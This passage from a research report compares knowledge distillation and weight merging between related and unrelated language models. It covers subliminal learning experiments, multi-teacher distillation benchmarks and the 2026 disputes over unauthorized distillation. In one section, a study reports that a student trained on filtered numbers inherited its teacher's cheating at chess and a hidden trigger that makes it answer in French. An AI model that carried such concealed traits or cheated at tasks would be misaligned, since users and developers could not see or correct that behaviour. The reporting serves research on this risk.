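The first bracket is mostly a difference in style between the two series, and the second is what changes as the teacher's series gets more capable. Suppose S is 0.50, R is 0.10 and T is 0.20. The total is −0.92, so ordinary on-policy training discourages the token. But the first bracket is −1.61 and the second is +0.69. The teacher gives the token twice the probability that the weaker model in its series does, but the difference in style outweighs this in the total.

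Gu and colleagues trained on the second bracket alone, with a penalty for moving away from the starting student. The table gives average scores on seven maths tests, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the teacher. Both on-policy methods started from the student already trained on the teacher's text.

| Student | Before | After teacher's text | After standard on-policy | After corrected on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
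| Granite-4.1-3B | 12.7 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.2 | 28.8 | 34.9 | 37.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 12.8 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.7 |

Standard on-policy training added only one point to what Granite, the IBM student, had learned from the text, while the correction added 6.5. So the training signal caused part of the apparent limit on transfer between unrelated models. The correction requires a weaker model related to the teacher, but for one teacher Gu and colleagues used the teacher itself with some of its parts switched off.

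Their results are weaker evidence about common bases than they seem. "Family" here means a release series, and the Qwen3 teacher that worked well didn't share a base with the Qwen3 student either, since it had 30 billion weights and the student had 4 billion. Similar data and training methods can apparently provide much of the compatibility that a common base would.

A developer may also have better options than distilling from a teacher in a different model family. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), on-policy distillation from such a teacher improved a 1.5-billion-parameter student, but consistently less than reinforcement learning did.

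### Does family matter when the student only reads?

Training on a teacher's text makes fewer demands on compatibility, because nobody has to compare the two models' probabilities. The choice of teacher still makes a large difference. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 maths problems and trained five students on each teacher's solutions. These are some of the average scores on four maths tests:

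| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Llama-3.1-8B student | Qwen2.5-7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 15.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 28.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 23.7 | 48.3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 14.5 | 35.2 |

The Llama student learned more from Qwen and DeepSeek teachers than from Nemotron, which NVIDIA developed from a larger Llama model. The Llama student learned most from a Qwen model half its own size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was a poor teacher for both students despite its high scores. Yang and colleagues found no simple rule based on size or family for which teachers work best.

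They did find that students learned best from somewhat unfamiliar text. Text that the student already gave a high probability taught it little, and text that it gave a very low probability, such as GPT-OSS's, was hard to learn from. The most useful solutions contained tokens that the student gave a low probability but still ranked above most alternatives. A measure combining token probability and rank predicted the students' results well, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, and developers can calculate it before training.

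In a chemistry experiment, a teacher that shared the student's base gave better results overall than a larger teacher that did not. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) compared a specialist built from the student's own base, Qwen3-8B, with the larger Qwen3-14B. Training on the larger model's text raised the student's score on one group of tests by 6.5 points but lowered it on two others by 3.9 and 5.0. The specialist had also received special training in chemistry, so the shared base may not explain its advantage.

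### Subliminal learning

In work first posted in 2025 and later published in *Nature*, Cloud, Le and colleagues described a kind of transfer that seems to depend much more on a common base. They called it subliminal learning: a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that has no apparent connection with the trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reproduced the effect as follows:

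1. Tell a model in its instructions that it loves cats. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers, and discard any response that contains anything else or could refer to cats.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the remaining numbers, without the instructions.
4. Ask the copy to name its favourite animal.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered "cat" 2.0% of the time. After training on the numbers, it did so 67.7% of the time.

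The student may have inherited only a topic, not a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) made some teachers that loved cats and others that hated them. When asked what animal they loved, students of the cat-hating teachers named a cat in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. This varied by trait, however. Students of a teacher that hated crimson rarely called it their favourite colour.

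### Why a common starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a short piece of mathematics. Let θ₀ be the weights from which the teacher and student both start. Let g be the gradient of the trait, meaning the direction in which a small change to the weights strengthens the trait fastest. The teacher takes a small step of size a in that direction:

θ_T = θ₀ + a·g

The step also slightly changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs, such as lists of numbers. If the matrix J records how much each of these outputs responds to each weight, the outputs change by about a·Jg.

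The student then trains to match the new outputs. If its loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, one training step of size b moves its weights by b·Jᵀ(a·Jg). The effect on the student's own trait is the dot product of that movement with g:

change in trait = ab · gᵀJᵀJg = ab · ‖Jg‖²

Because a squared length is never negative, matching the teacher on numbers can, to a first approximation, only strengthen the student's trait or leave it unchanged.

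An unrelated student has a different gradient, g′, and a different matrix, J′. Its trait changes by

ab · (J′g′) · (Jg)

plus the effect of any differences between the models' outputs that existed beforehand. The dot product of two different vectors can be positive, negative or zero. The guarantee has gone, but nothing in the mathematics forbids transfer.

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. The trait equals w₁, and some unrelated output equals w₁ + 2w₂. The teacher raises w₁ by 0.1, so the output rises by 0.1. A training step with b = 0.2 matches that rise by raising the student's w₁ by 0.02 and its w₂ by 0.04, so the trait rises by 0.02. In an unrelated student, the same output might equal −w₁ + 2w₂. Matching the rise would then lower w₁ by 0.02, weakening the trait.

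Real training takes many steps, so the squared form no longer holds. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to many steps and tested it on handwritten digits. They gave a small network some extra outputs unrelated to its task, and trained a teacher to recognise digits using only the ordinary outputs. The student then learned to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. A student with the teacher's starting weights recognised 75% of real digits without having trained on any, while one with different starting weights recognised 9.5%, about the same as guessing.

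Blank and colleagues found that, in language models, the instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal state. Adding it makes the model talk about cats and also changes which numbers it writes, in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the changes in the numbers, so a copy of the same model trained on those numbers learns a similar vector. A different model represents cats differently, so it has no reason to learn its own version of the vector.

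### Conflicting tests across models

Experiments in 2026 have given conflicting results on whether a model can pick up traits by training on numbers generated by an unrelated model. Blank and colleagues found that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in either direction. Even within the Qwen2.5 series, training on numbers from the 7B model changed how often four other sizes answered "cat" by only −3.7 to +0.7 points.

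*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a small effect between different base models. Its experiments used a million number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats, a hundred times as many examples as in Blank and colleagues' standard set-up. A Llama-3.1-8B student answered "cat" in none of 1,000 tries before training and in a few percent of its answers afterwards. A Qwen student trained on the same data reached 57% to 80%.

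Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the broadest test in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They did thousands of training runs with different settings, mainly on Pythia, a set of small research models, and small versions of OLMo. In each run, they trained a student from a biased teacher and measured the probability the student gave to the target animal. They counted a run as a success only if that probability was higher than in every control student, whose teachers had no such bias.

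| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Each of these rates is above chance, so transfer doesn't strictly require a common base, the same architecture or even the same training data. But the medians cover only the successful runs. Between Pythia and OLMo, the 2.5-point median covers only the 14% of runs that beat the best control. A median over all the runs would presumably show a much wider gap between related and unrelated models.

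"Shared initialisation" can mean starting from the same random weights or from the same trained base model, and sharing the trained base matters more. The models in the second row had identical random weights before pre-training but saw the data in different orders, so they became different base models. They transferred traits far less well than copies of one trained model did. In the OLMo experiments, sharing only the random starting weights gave no clear advantage over sharing nothing.

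These results can be reconciled, because an effect of a point or two is easy to miss with 10,000 examples and a few thousand sampled answers, while Tang and colleagues measured probabilities directly over many runs. Their detailed experiments used models with only 160 million to 1 billion weights, and some of the strongest Pythia transfer between different models came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. Hidden transfer of traits through numbers is probably weak between unrelated large models in ordinary use, but nobody has shown that it is zero.

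### When the teacher reveals its probabilities

The advantage of a common base largely disappeared when Tang and colleagues switched to on-policy distillation with soft labels. The students trained on their own continuations of ordinary text. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base.

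This transfer was less hidden than it sounds, because the teacher could give "bear" a raised probability even when nobody had mentioned a bear, and the student could learn from that directly. Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss in a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's most likely tokens. Almost nothing then transferred from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one, though a little still transferred between copies of the same model. It seems that a student can learn whatever the teacher's probabilities openly express even if the two models are unrelated, but that hidden transfer mostly requires a shared base.

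### Wanted skills and unwanted traits

Useful skills can also pass through the hidden channel. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count the letters in a phrase and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. They removed anything about counting letters or spelling, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, closing almost half the gap to the teacher's 95.2%. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, trained on answers from a Qwen letter-counting teacher, reached only 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. Direct training on counting letters took Nemotron to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the skill.

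This gives a common base an advantage for pooling. For example, a student with the same base as the accounts department's agent might pick up some of that agent's lessons from its answers to unrelated questions, even if nobody thought to ask about those lessons.

The same channel can also transfer behavior that no developer would want. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game, then trained a copy of the original model to match the teacher's predictions on number sequences. The copy tried to cheat in 58% of its games, compared with 11% for the original model. In another test, a student trained on numbers learned to answer in French on about 24% of prompts that contained a woman's name, and never on other prompts. Reading the training data wouldn't have revealed either behavior. These tasks are artificial, and Dubiński and colleagues say they haven't established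 how much such transfer matters in commercial training.

An unrelated teacher offers some protection against this, but not against visible faults in its writing. For example, MiniMax-M2.7's Qwen students picked up its habit of giving overlong answers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites work in which a teacher's bias passed to another model more readily through ordinary prose than through numbers.

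A shared base therefore affects how well distillation works, while merging usually doesn't work at all without one. A developer that knows which skills it wants can get many of them from an unrelated teacher, though this takes more preparation and may give a lower final score. An unrelated teacher is also less likely to pass on traits the developer can't see. A related teacher is better when the developer trusts it but doesn't know everything it has learned.

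## When models do share a base, do developers merge or distil?

Many developers distil, although they could merge. In 2026 it became common to train several specialists from one checkpoint, each in its own domain, and then combine them into a single model. Because the specialists share a base and architecture, a developer could merge their weights in minutes. Several well-known developers use distillation instead, and whether it's worth the extra computation is still disputed.

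Training specialists separately lets each team choose its own problems, rewards and training algorithm, and improve one specialist without retraining the rest. The hard part is the last step, combining what all the specialists learned into one model.

The most popular method for this step is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which the specialist for each prompt's domain acts as the teacher. The student is usually a copy of the shared checkpoint. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers used MOPD. It names two exceptions, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, whose developers fine-tuned the student on text the specialists had generated.

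The word "merging" can mislead because it can also refer to distillation. Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), on an open model with 501 billion weights, has a section headed "Merging Experts with On-Policy Distillation", where "merging" means combining the experts' abilities through distillation.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains why the KwaiKAT team at the Chinese company Kuaishou chose distillation. The team trained five expert models, one each for software engineering, tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge. It writes that parameter averaging, task arithmetic and fine-tuning on one domain after another often produce a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain makes another worse. According to the team, merging disrupts structures inside each expert's weights, and fine-tuning on fixed text creates a mismatch between the text a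 student model is trained on and the text it later generates.

### A controlled comparison

Xie and colleagues, who work at Apple and Duke University, tested whether MOPD is better than the cheaper options. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, three from Qwen and one from Mistral. From each model they trained two sets of three specialists by reinforcement learning:

- The mixed set had specialists in maths, following instructions and querying databases over several steps.
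- The agent set had specialists in querying databases, doing household tasks in a text simulation and shopping on a simulated website.

They measured the results on eleven benchmarks. Those in the specialists' domains showed how much the student had gained, and the others showed what it had lost. For the first group, they calculated

recovery = 100 × Σ (student − base) / Σ (best specialist − base)

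where each term is a benchmark score and the sums run over all the benchmarks in the group. Suppose the base scores 40 and 60 on two tests, the best specialists score 60 and 70, and the student scores 58 and 71. Recovery is (18 + 11)/(20 + 10), or 97%. The student's extra point on the second test hides part of its shortfall on the first.

Xie and colleagues compared four kinds of distillation: fine-tuning on the specialists' text, matching their soft labels on that text, MOPD, and a hybrid they call Offline-MOPD. In the hybrid, the student writes each response itself, but the earlier steps of a long task come from a recording of the specialist, so the simulated website or household doesn't have to run during training. They kept only the specialists' successful attempts and tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) separately for each method. They also tested eleven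 merging methods. The table gives recovery in per cent.

| Model and specialists | Fine-tuning on text | Soft labels | Offline-MOPD | MOPD | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mixed | 98.2 | 97.3 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, agents | 99.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, mixed | 98.6 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 101.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, agents | 96.4 | 97.0 | 94.8 | 95.9 | 86.8 |
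| Ministral-3-3B, mixed | 95.5 | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Ministral-3-3B, agents | 95.1 | 93.3 | 95.4 | 97.9 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed | 94.7 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 96.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, agents | 98.3 | 96.8 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 88.3 |

No kind of distillation was consistently best, and all of them recovered at least 93%. Merging was less predictable, recovering an average of 99.0% over the two sets on Qwen3-8B but 87.3% on Qwen3-1.7B. It averaged 96.6% on the mixed sets and 87.9% on the agent sets, where the specialists' skills overlap more and their task vectors are more likely to interfere.

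MOPD did have a small advantage outside the specialists' domains. Its students lost an average of 2.5 points there, compared with 3.6 for fine-tuning on text and 2.7 for merging. A single model trained on all the domains together lost only 1.1 points and recovered 92% to 104% of the specialists' gains. This is a serious alternative for a developer who has all the training problems in one place, but it doesn't help combine models that have already learned different things.

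Xie and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why training on a specialist's text can work so well. Let L be the KL divergence from specialist to student, added up over every token of a response and averaged over the specialist's responses. The student's success rate then differs from the specialist's by at most

√(L/2)

If L is 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Small errors can still compound when the student generates its own text, but a student that matches the specialist closely enough over whole responses can't perform much worse. A student with the same architecture could in principle bring L to zero, since it could have the same weights as the specialist. This part of the argument requires a matching architecture and tokenizer, but not a common base. It doesn't guarantee that one student can match several specialists at once. The bound also applies to unfiltered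 text, whereas the experiments used only successful attempts.

### Merging needs the right coefficients

Xie and colleagues tuned the coefficients behind the table's merging scores on validation problems. On those problems, a plain average of the three Qwen3-8B specialists recovered only 54% of the gains for the mixed set and 50% for the agents, the usual dilution from averaging. The coefficients they chose for the agents were 1.25, 0.95 and 0.80, which add up to 3, rather than 1 as in a plain average.

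Larger coefficients cause more interference. With all three set to 0.7, the merged Ministral model recovered 99% of the household specialist's gain but 15% of the shopping specialist's, and its database score fell well below the base model's. This is an extreme case of the KwaiKAT team's see-saw effect. The setting Xie and colleagues chose from 64 candidates was much better balanced, but it recovered only 77.6%, the figure shown in the table.

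Merging can also fail abruptly. For one Qwen3-8B merge, raising the maths coefficient from 1.3 to 1.6 with the other coefficients fixed changed maths recovery from 83% to −118%. Merging the weights takes minutes on an ordinary processor, but testing each candidate takes GPU time. The developer has to test every skill that matters, because a merge could remove an untested skill without anyone noticing.

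### What MOPD costs

For Qwen3-8B, a full MOPD run took 383 GPU-hours on the mixed set and 416 on the agent set. Fine-tuning on text took 26 and 18 GPU-hours, so MOPD used 14.8 and 23.1 times as much GPU time for about the same recovery. On the eight GPUs that Xie and colleagues used, a MOPD run takes about two days and fine-tuning takes two or three hours.

Scoring by the specialists takes less than 3% of this time. About 90% goes to generating the student's responses and, in the agent tasks, waiting for the simulated environment.

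The ratios leave out the compute used to generate the specialists' text, which was 14 GPU-hours for the mixed set and 45 for the agents. Including all of it in a single fine-tuning run lowers the ratios to about 9.7 and 6.6. A developer who repeats the training with different settings can reuse the text, so the ratio in practice should fall between the two estimates. Training on soft labels took little more compute than plain fine-tuning, at 52 GPU-hours for the mixed set and 26 for the agents. Offline-MOPD saved more than half of MOPD's time on the mixed set but only about a seventh on the agents.

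### A smaller student with larger teachers

Xie and colleagues also used the 8-billion-weight specialists to train the 1.7-billion-weight student. Ordinary merging was not possible here because Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B have different bases and shapes. The last two columns show the average change, in points, on tests outside the specialists' domains.

| Method | Recovery, mixed | Recovery, agents | Other tests, mixed | Other tests, agents |
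|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on text | 92.5% | 99.3% | −9.2 | −14.8 |
| Soft labels | 88.6% | 93.0% | −8.4 | −11.7 |
| Offline-MOPD | 80.9% | 78.9% | −3.0 | −1.1 |
| MOPD | 77.4% | 73.3% | −2.3 | −3.3 |

The methods differ a great deal when the specialists are larger than the student. Fine-tuning on the specialists' text transferred nearly all of their gain on the agent tasks, but lowered the student's score on everything else by almost 15 points, compared with 5.4 points when the specialists were the student's own size. MOPD transferred about three-quarters of the gain and lowered the other scores much less.

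On these figures, MOPD looks better when the teacher is unlike the student and the student has many existing skills it could lose. Fine-tuning looks better when only the new skill matters. The test used one student and teachers from its own model series, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

### Why other studies favour MOPD

Several papers report that on-policy distillation is clearly better than fine-tuning on text. Xie and colleagues reran four of these comparisons, tuning both methods and training on the teachers' successful attempts. The table shows on-policy distillation's lead in points.

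| Comparison | Task | Published lead | Lead after rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | Maths, code and instructions | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | School maths | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | Household simulation | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | Maths with tools | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Weak baselines apparently explain much of the published leads. In the main experiments with Qwen3-8B, the learning rate alone changed the fine-tuned student's validation score by up to 11.3 points, and removing the specialists' failed attempts added about 7 points of recovery. MOPD gained at most 1.6 points from the same filtering, because its student doesn't copy the specialists' text. Using unfiltered text and one learning rate for both methods therefore tends to favour MOPD.

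The reruns also have weaknesses. In three of the four, Xie and colleagues chose settings using the same benchmarks they report, which makes the results look better, although in those cases they also tuned on-policy distillation or used its published settings. Only the Open-MOPD comparison used specialists that shared the student's base.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain the disagreement differently in *Branch and Consolidate*. They argue that specialists trained only by reinforcement learning stay close to the shared checkpoint, which makes them easy to combine by almost any method. Commercial specialists often go through long fine-tuning first and end up further from it. The team, some of whom work at Kuaishou, tested this with six specialists, each made from the same 35-billion-parameter model by large-scale fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

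| Method | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Plain averaging | 24.1% |
| Standard MOPD | 30.0% |
| Best merging method | 42.3% |
| Best earlier version of MOPD | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 97.0% |

These results differ sharply from Xie and colleagues'. Merging and standard MOPD both did badly, so combining related specialists isn't always easy. Much of MOPD's failure came from training details. The standard version averages its loss over all tokens, which gives the most weight to the domains with the longest answers. When Liang and colleagues' method went back to this averaging, its recovery in the main stage fell by 30.6 points.

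The 10.7% for fine-tuning is less convincing. Liang and colleagues gave it the same learning rate as MOPD, one millionth, whereas Xie and colleagues got their best fine-tuning results with rates 2 to 20 times as high. The merging methods also ran with fixed coefficients. The specialists were only 3.6 points better than the student on average, so a one-point change in the average score changes recovery by 28 points. The experiment is good evidence that drift makes models harder to combine, but it doesn't show whether well-tuned fine-tuning would have lost to MOPD. Xie and colleagues' results with larger teachers give some reason to doubt that it would.

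Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for the drift explanation in *No Pain, More Gain*. They trained five specialists from one fine-tuned Qwen3-4B checkpoint, two by reinforcement learning and three by further fine-tuning on text. The table below shows the recovery in each specialist's domain, as implied by their benchmark scores. The last column is for their own method, which combines MOPD with merging.

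| Specialist | How it was trained | Standard MOPD | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Reinforcement learning | 96% | 94% |
| Instruction following | Reinforcement learning | 93% | 95% |
| Law | Fine-tuning on text | 25% | 78% |
| Tool use | Fine-tuning on text | 4% | 104% |
| Medicine | Fine-tuning on text | −4% | 63% |

All five specialists share the same base, yet MOPD recovered nearly everything from two of them and almost nothing from another two. The comparison is imperfect because the specialists differ in domain as well as training. The training text for law and medicine came from a larger Qwen model, so those specialists had probably picked up some of its writing style. Sharing a base evidently doesn't keep student and teacher compatible after enough fine-tuning.

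### Merging first, then distilling

Developers can use both methods. In three papers from the autumn of 2026, the student starts as a merge of the specialists and is then trained with MOPD. Liang and colleagues do the same.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, MOPD recovered an average of 42.8% from the shared checkpoint and 53.8% from an equal merge. Their full method keeps merging during training:

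1. Start from an equal merge of the specialists.
2. Train with MOPD for 25 updates.
3. Test the student in each domain.
4. Wherever recovery is 60% or less, add 0.3 times that specialist's task vector to the student's weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, finishing with MOPD, for 100 updates in all.

This recovered 86.9%. Adding the same total amount of each task vector at the start gave 79.0%, and adding it all after MOPD gave 23.3%, worse than no merging. Merging apparently helps by preparing the student to learn, and distillation then repairs what the merge disrupted.

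A student's score before MOPD poorly predicted how much it would learn. Kim and colleagues compared a merged student with one that had first trained on the specialists' text. They had each student begin answers and a specialist finish them. The specialist usually did better with the merged student's beginnings, even where that student was no better by itself. Liang and colleagues found something similar when they measured the overlap between the student's and specialist's most likely tokens. An equal-weight merge raised this overlap by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points for their six specialists. Starting from the merge instead of the shared checkpoint raised recovery from 71.4% to 91.3% after the main stage of their method.

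Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *P2-MOPD*, repeated Kim and colleagues' set-up without the tool-use specialist and went a step further. They let training adjust the merging coefficients as well as the weights. Each weight matrix in the student has the form

W = B + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + α₃τ₃ + α₄τ₄

where the τs are the specialists' task vectors, which stay fixed, and training changes both B and the αs.

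| Method | Recovery, 4 billion weights | Recovery, 1.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal merge, no training | 43.0% | 32.4% |
| MOPD from the shared checkpoint | 46.8% | −15.7% |
| MOPD from the merge | 83.1% | 80.9% |
| MOPD from the merge, coefficients also trained | 94.9% | 94.7% |

The negative figure is mostly due to medicine, where the small student's score fell from 44.1% to 5.2%. Medicine also lagged when MOPD started from the merge. Wang and colleagues attributed this to ordinary MOPD barely moving the student's weights in the direction of the medical task vector. With trainable coefficients, the average medical coefficient rose from 0.25 to about 0.64, and medicine caught up. Replacing the task vectors with random directions brought no improvement, so the benefit came from the content of the specialists' weights, not from the extra trainable parameters.

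The third paper, *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, by Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers models that handle images as well as text. Its five specialists all come from one 30-billion-weight Qwen model, which averaged 58.1 over five domains. Merging the specialists equally gave a score of 67.6 with no further training, the same score the original model reached after 200 updates of MOPD. After 50 updates, the student that started from the merged model scored 69.8, and the student that started from the original model scored 66.5. Picking the best specialist for each domain would give 70.9.

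One of the five, a specialist in reading documents, was also a good starting point. It had already trained on data from all the domains, and it scored 68.4 by itself and 69.7 after 50 updates of MOPD, practically the same as the merged student. So some of the advantage comes from starting with a student that is already good in all the domains, whether or not it was made by merging.

### Is the shared base what decides?

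A shared base makes merging possible, but drift, overlap between the specialists' skills, model size and the GPU budget all seem to matter more when developers choose a method. MOPD's popularity is weak evidence that it's the best method, because fine-tuning and merging, when tuned, did well in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Its popularity does show that some of the developers best placed to merge weights don't rely on merging alone.

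These results don't show that developers could do without the shared base. Specialists from one checkpoint have the same tokenizer and architecture and, unless they have diverged, similar writing styles, which makes distillation easier. The strongest results also depended on merging at the start of training or during it, which requires compatible weights. Liang and colleagues say that their method relies on this and leave teachers with other architectures to future work. Recovery of 97% or 99% between models that share a base therefore doesn't show what a student could learn from another company's model.

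## Who can distil from whom?

A developer can distil from any model whose text it can collect, so rivals are limited mostly by access and permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. US officials and both companies say that Chinese developers have trained on those outputs anyway. If they are right, capabilities are already passing between unrelated models outside the laboratory, though mostly in one direction.

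### The 2026 dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using its Claude models to improve their own (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs. In a June letter, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). The think tank SCSP collected Anthropic's counts in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

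| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Month of accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June |

SCSP stresses that these counts are allegations by Anthropic, which sells Claude, and have not been independently verified. Anthropic later gave a much larger figure for Alibaba, 151 million queries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*. That figure may include the exchanges cited in the June letter.

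In a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the four companies above, along with StepFun and Z.ai, of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies say distillation is the "core" of the six companies' strategy. They also say Moonshot used models from all four American developers and trained its Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. If so, Kimi K3 had at least one unrelated teacher, and probably several.

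China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July, at talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that distillation was a widely adopted industry technique and that the accusations were an attempt to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

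The two sides disagree about authorisation, which SCSP calls the key distinction, rather than about the technique. Anthropic also calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", and US companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones.

The account of the Chengdu talks comes from a Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. Some of the evidence comes from Chinese researchers themselves. In a November 2024 paper, Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material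 for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In a 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents to help train a smaller model to coordinate them.

These papers are good evidence that hard-label distillation between unrelated models is ordinary practice, but they don't show how much it contributed to the leading commercial models. Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but it found no government document instructing companies to distil American models.

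### How much of the narrowing gap does distillation explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, which fits either view.

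The timing gives some reason to doubt the official's version. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. From a chart of the index, SCSP estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before the campaigns that the agencies date from "at least late 2024", or just as they began, and the gap grew again during 2025. But Chinese developers may have trained on American outputs earlier than the agencies know, and the gap might have grown more without distillation.

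The low point in January 2025 came with DeepSeek's R1, which the agencies say DeepSeek trained partly on the outputs of American models. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models. This possible mistake makes the list poor evidence of how R1 caught up, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek.

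The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they mattered either. A small, well-chosen set can matter more than millions of routine exchanges. Li, Cao and colleagues got large gains in maths from only 17,000 solutions, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude could be important even though they are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models. Some exchanges aren't training data at all. According to the agencies, MiniMax also used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software development.

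The research group Epoch AI attempted an independent estimate in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It asked whether distillation could let a developer compete with rivals that have ten times its computing power. This is a realistic handicap, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (then often called Zhipu) combined. The evidence was patchy:

- Distilling R1 into Qwen models saved several times the pre-training compute on one science benchmark, but orders of magnitude on a maths benchmark. A narrow test can therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is overall.
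- Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit in this case.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models that taught them. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons, but the small models do worse at recalling facts.

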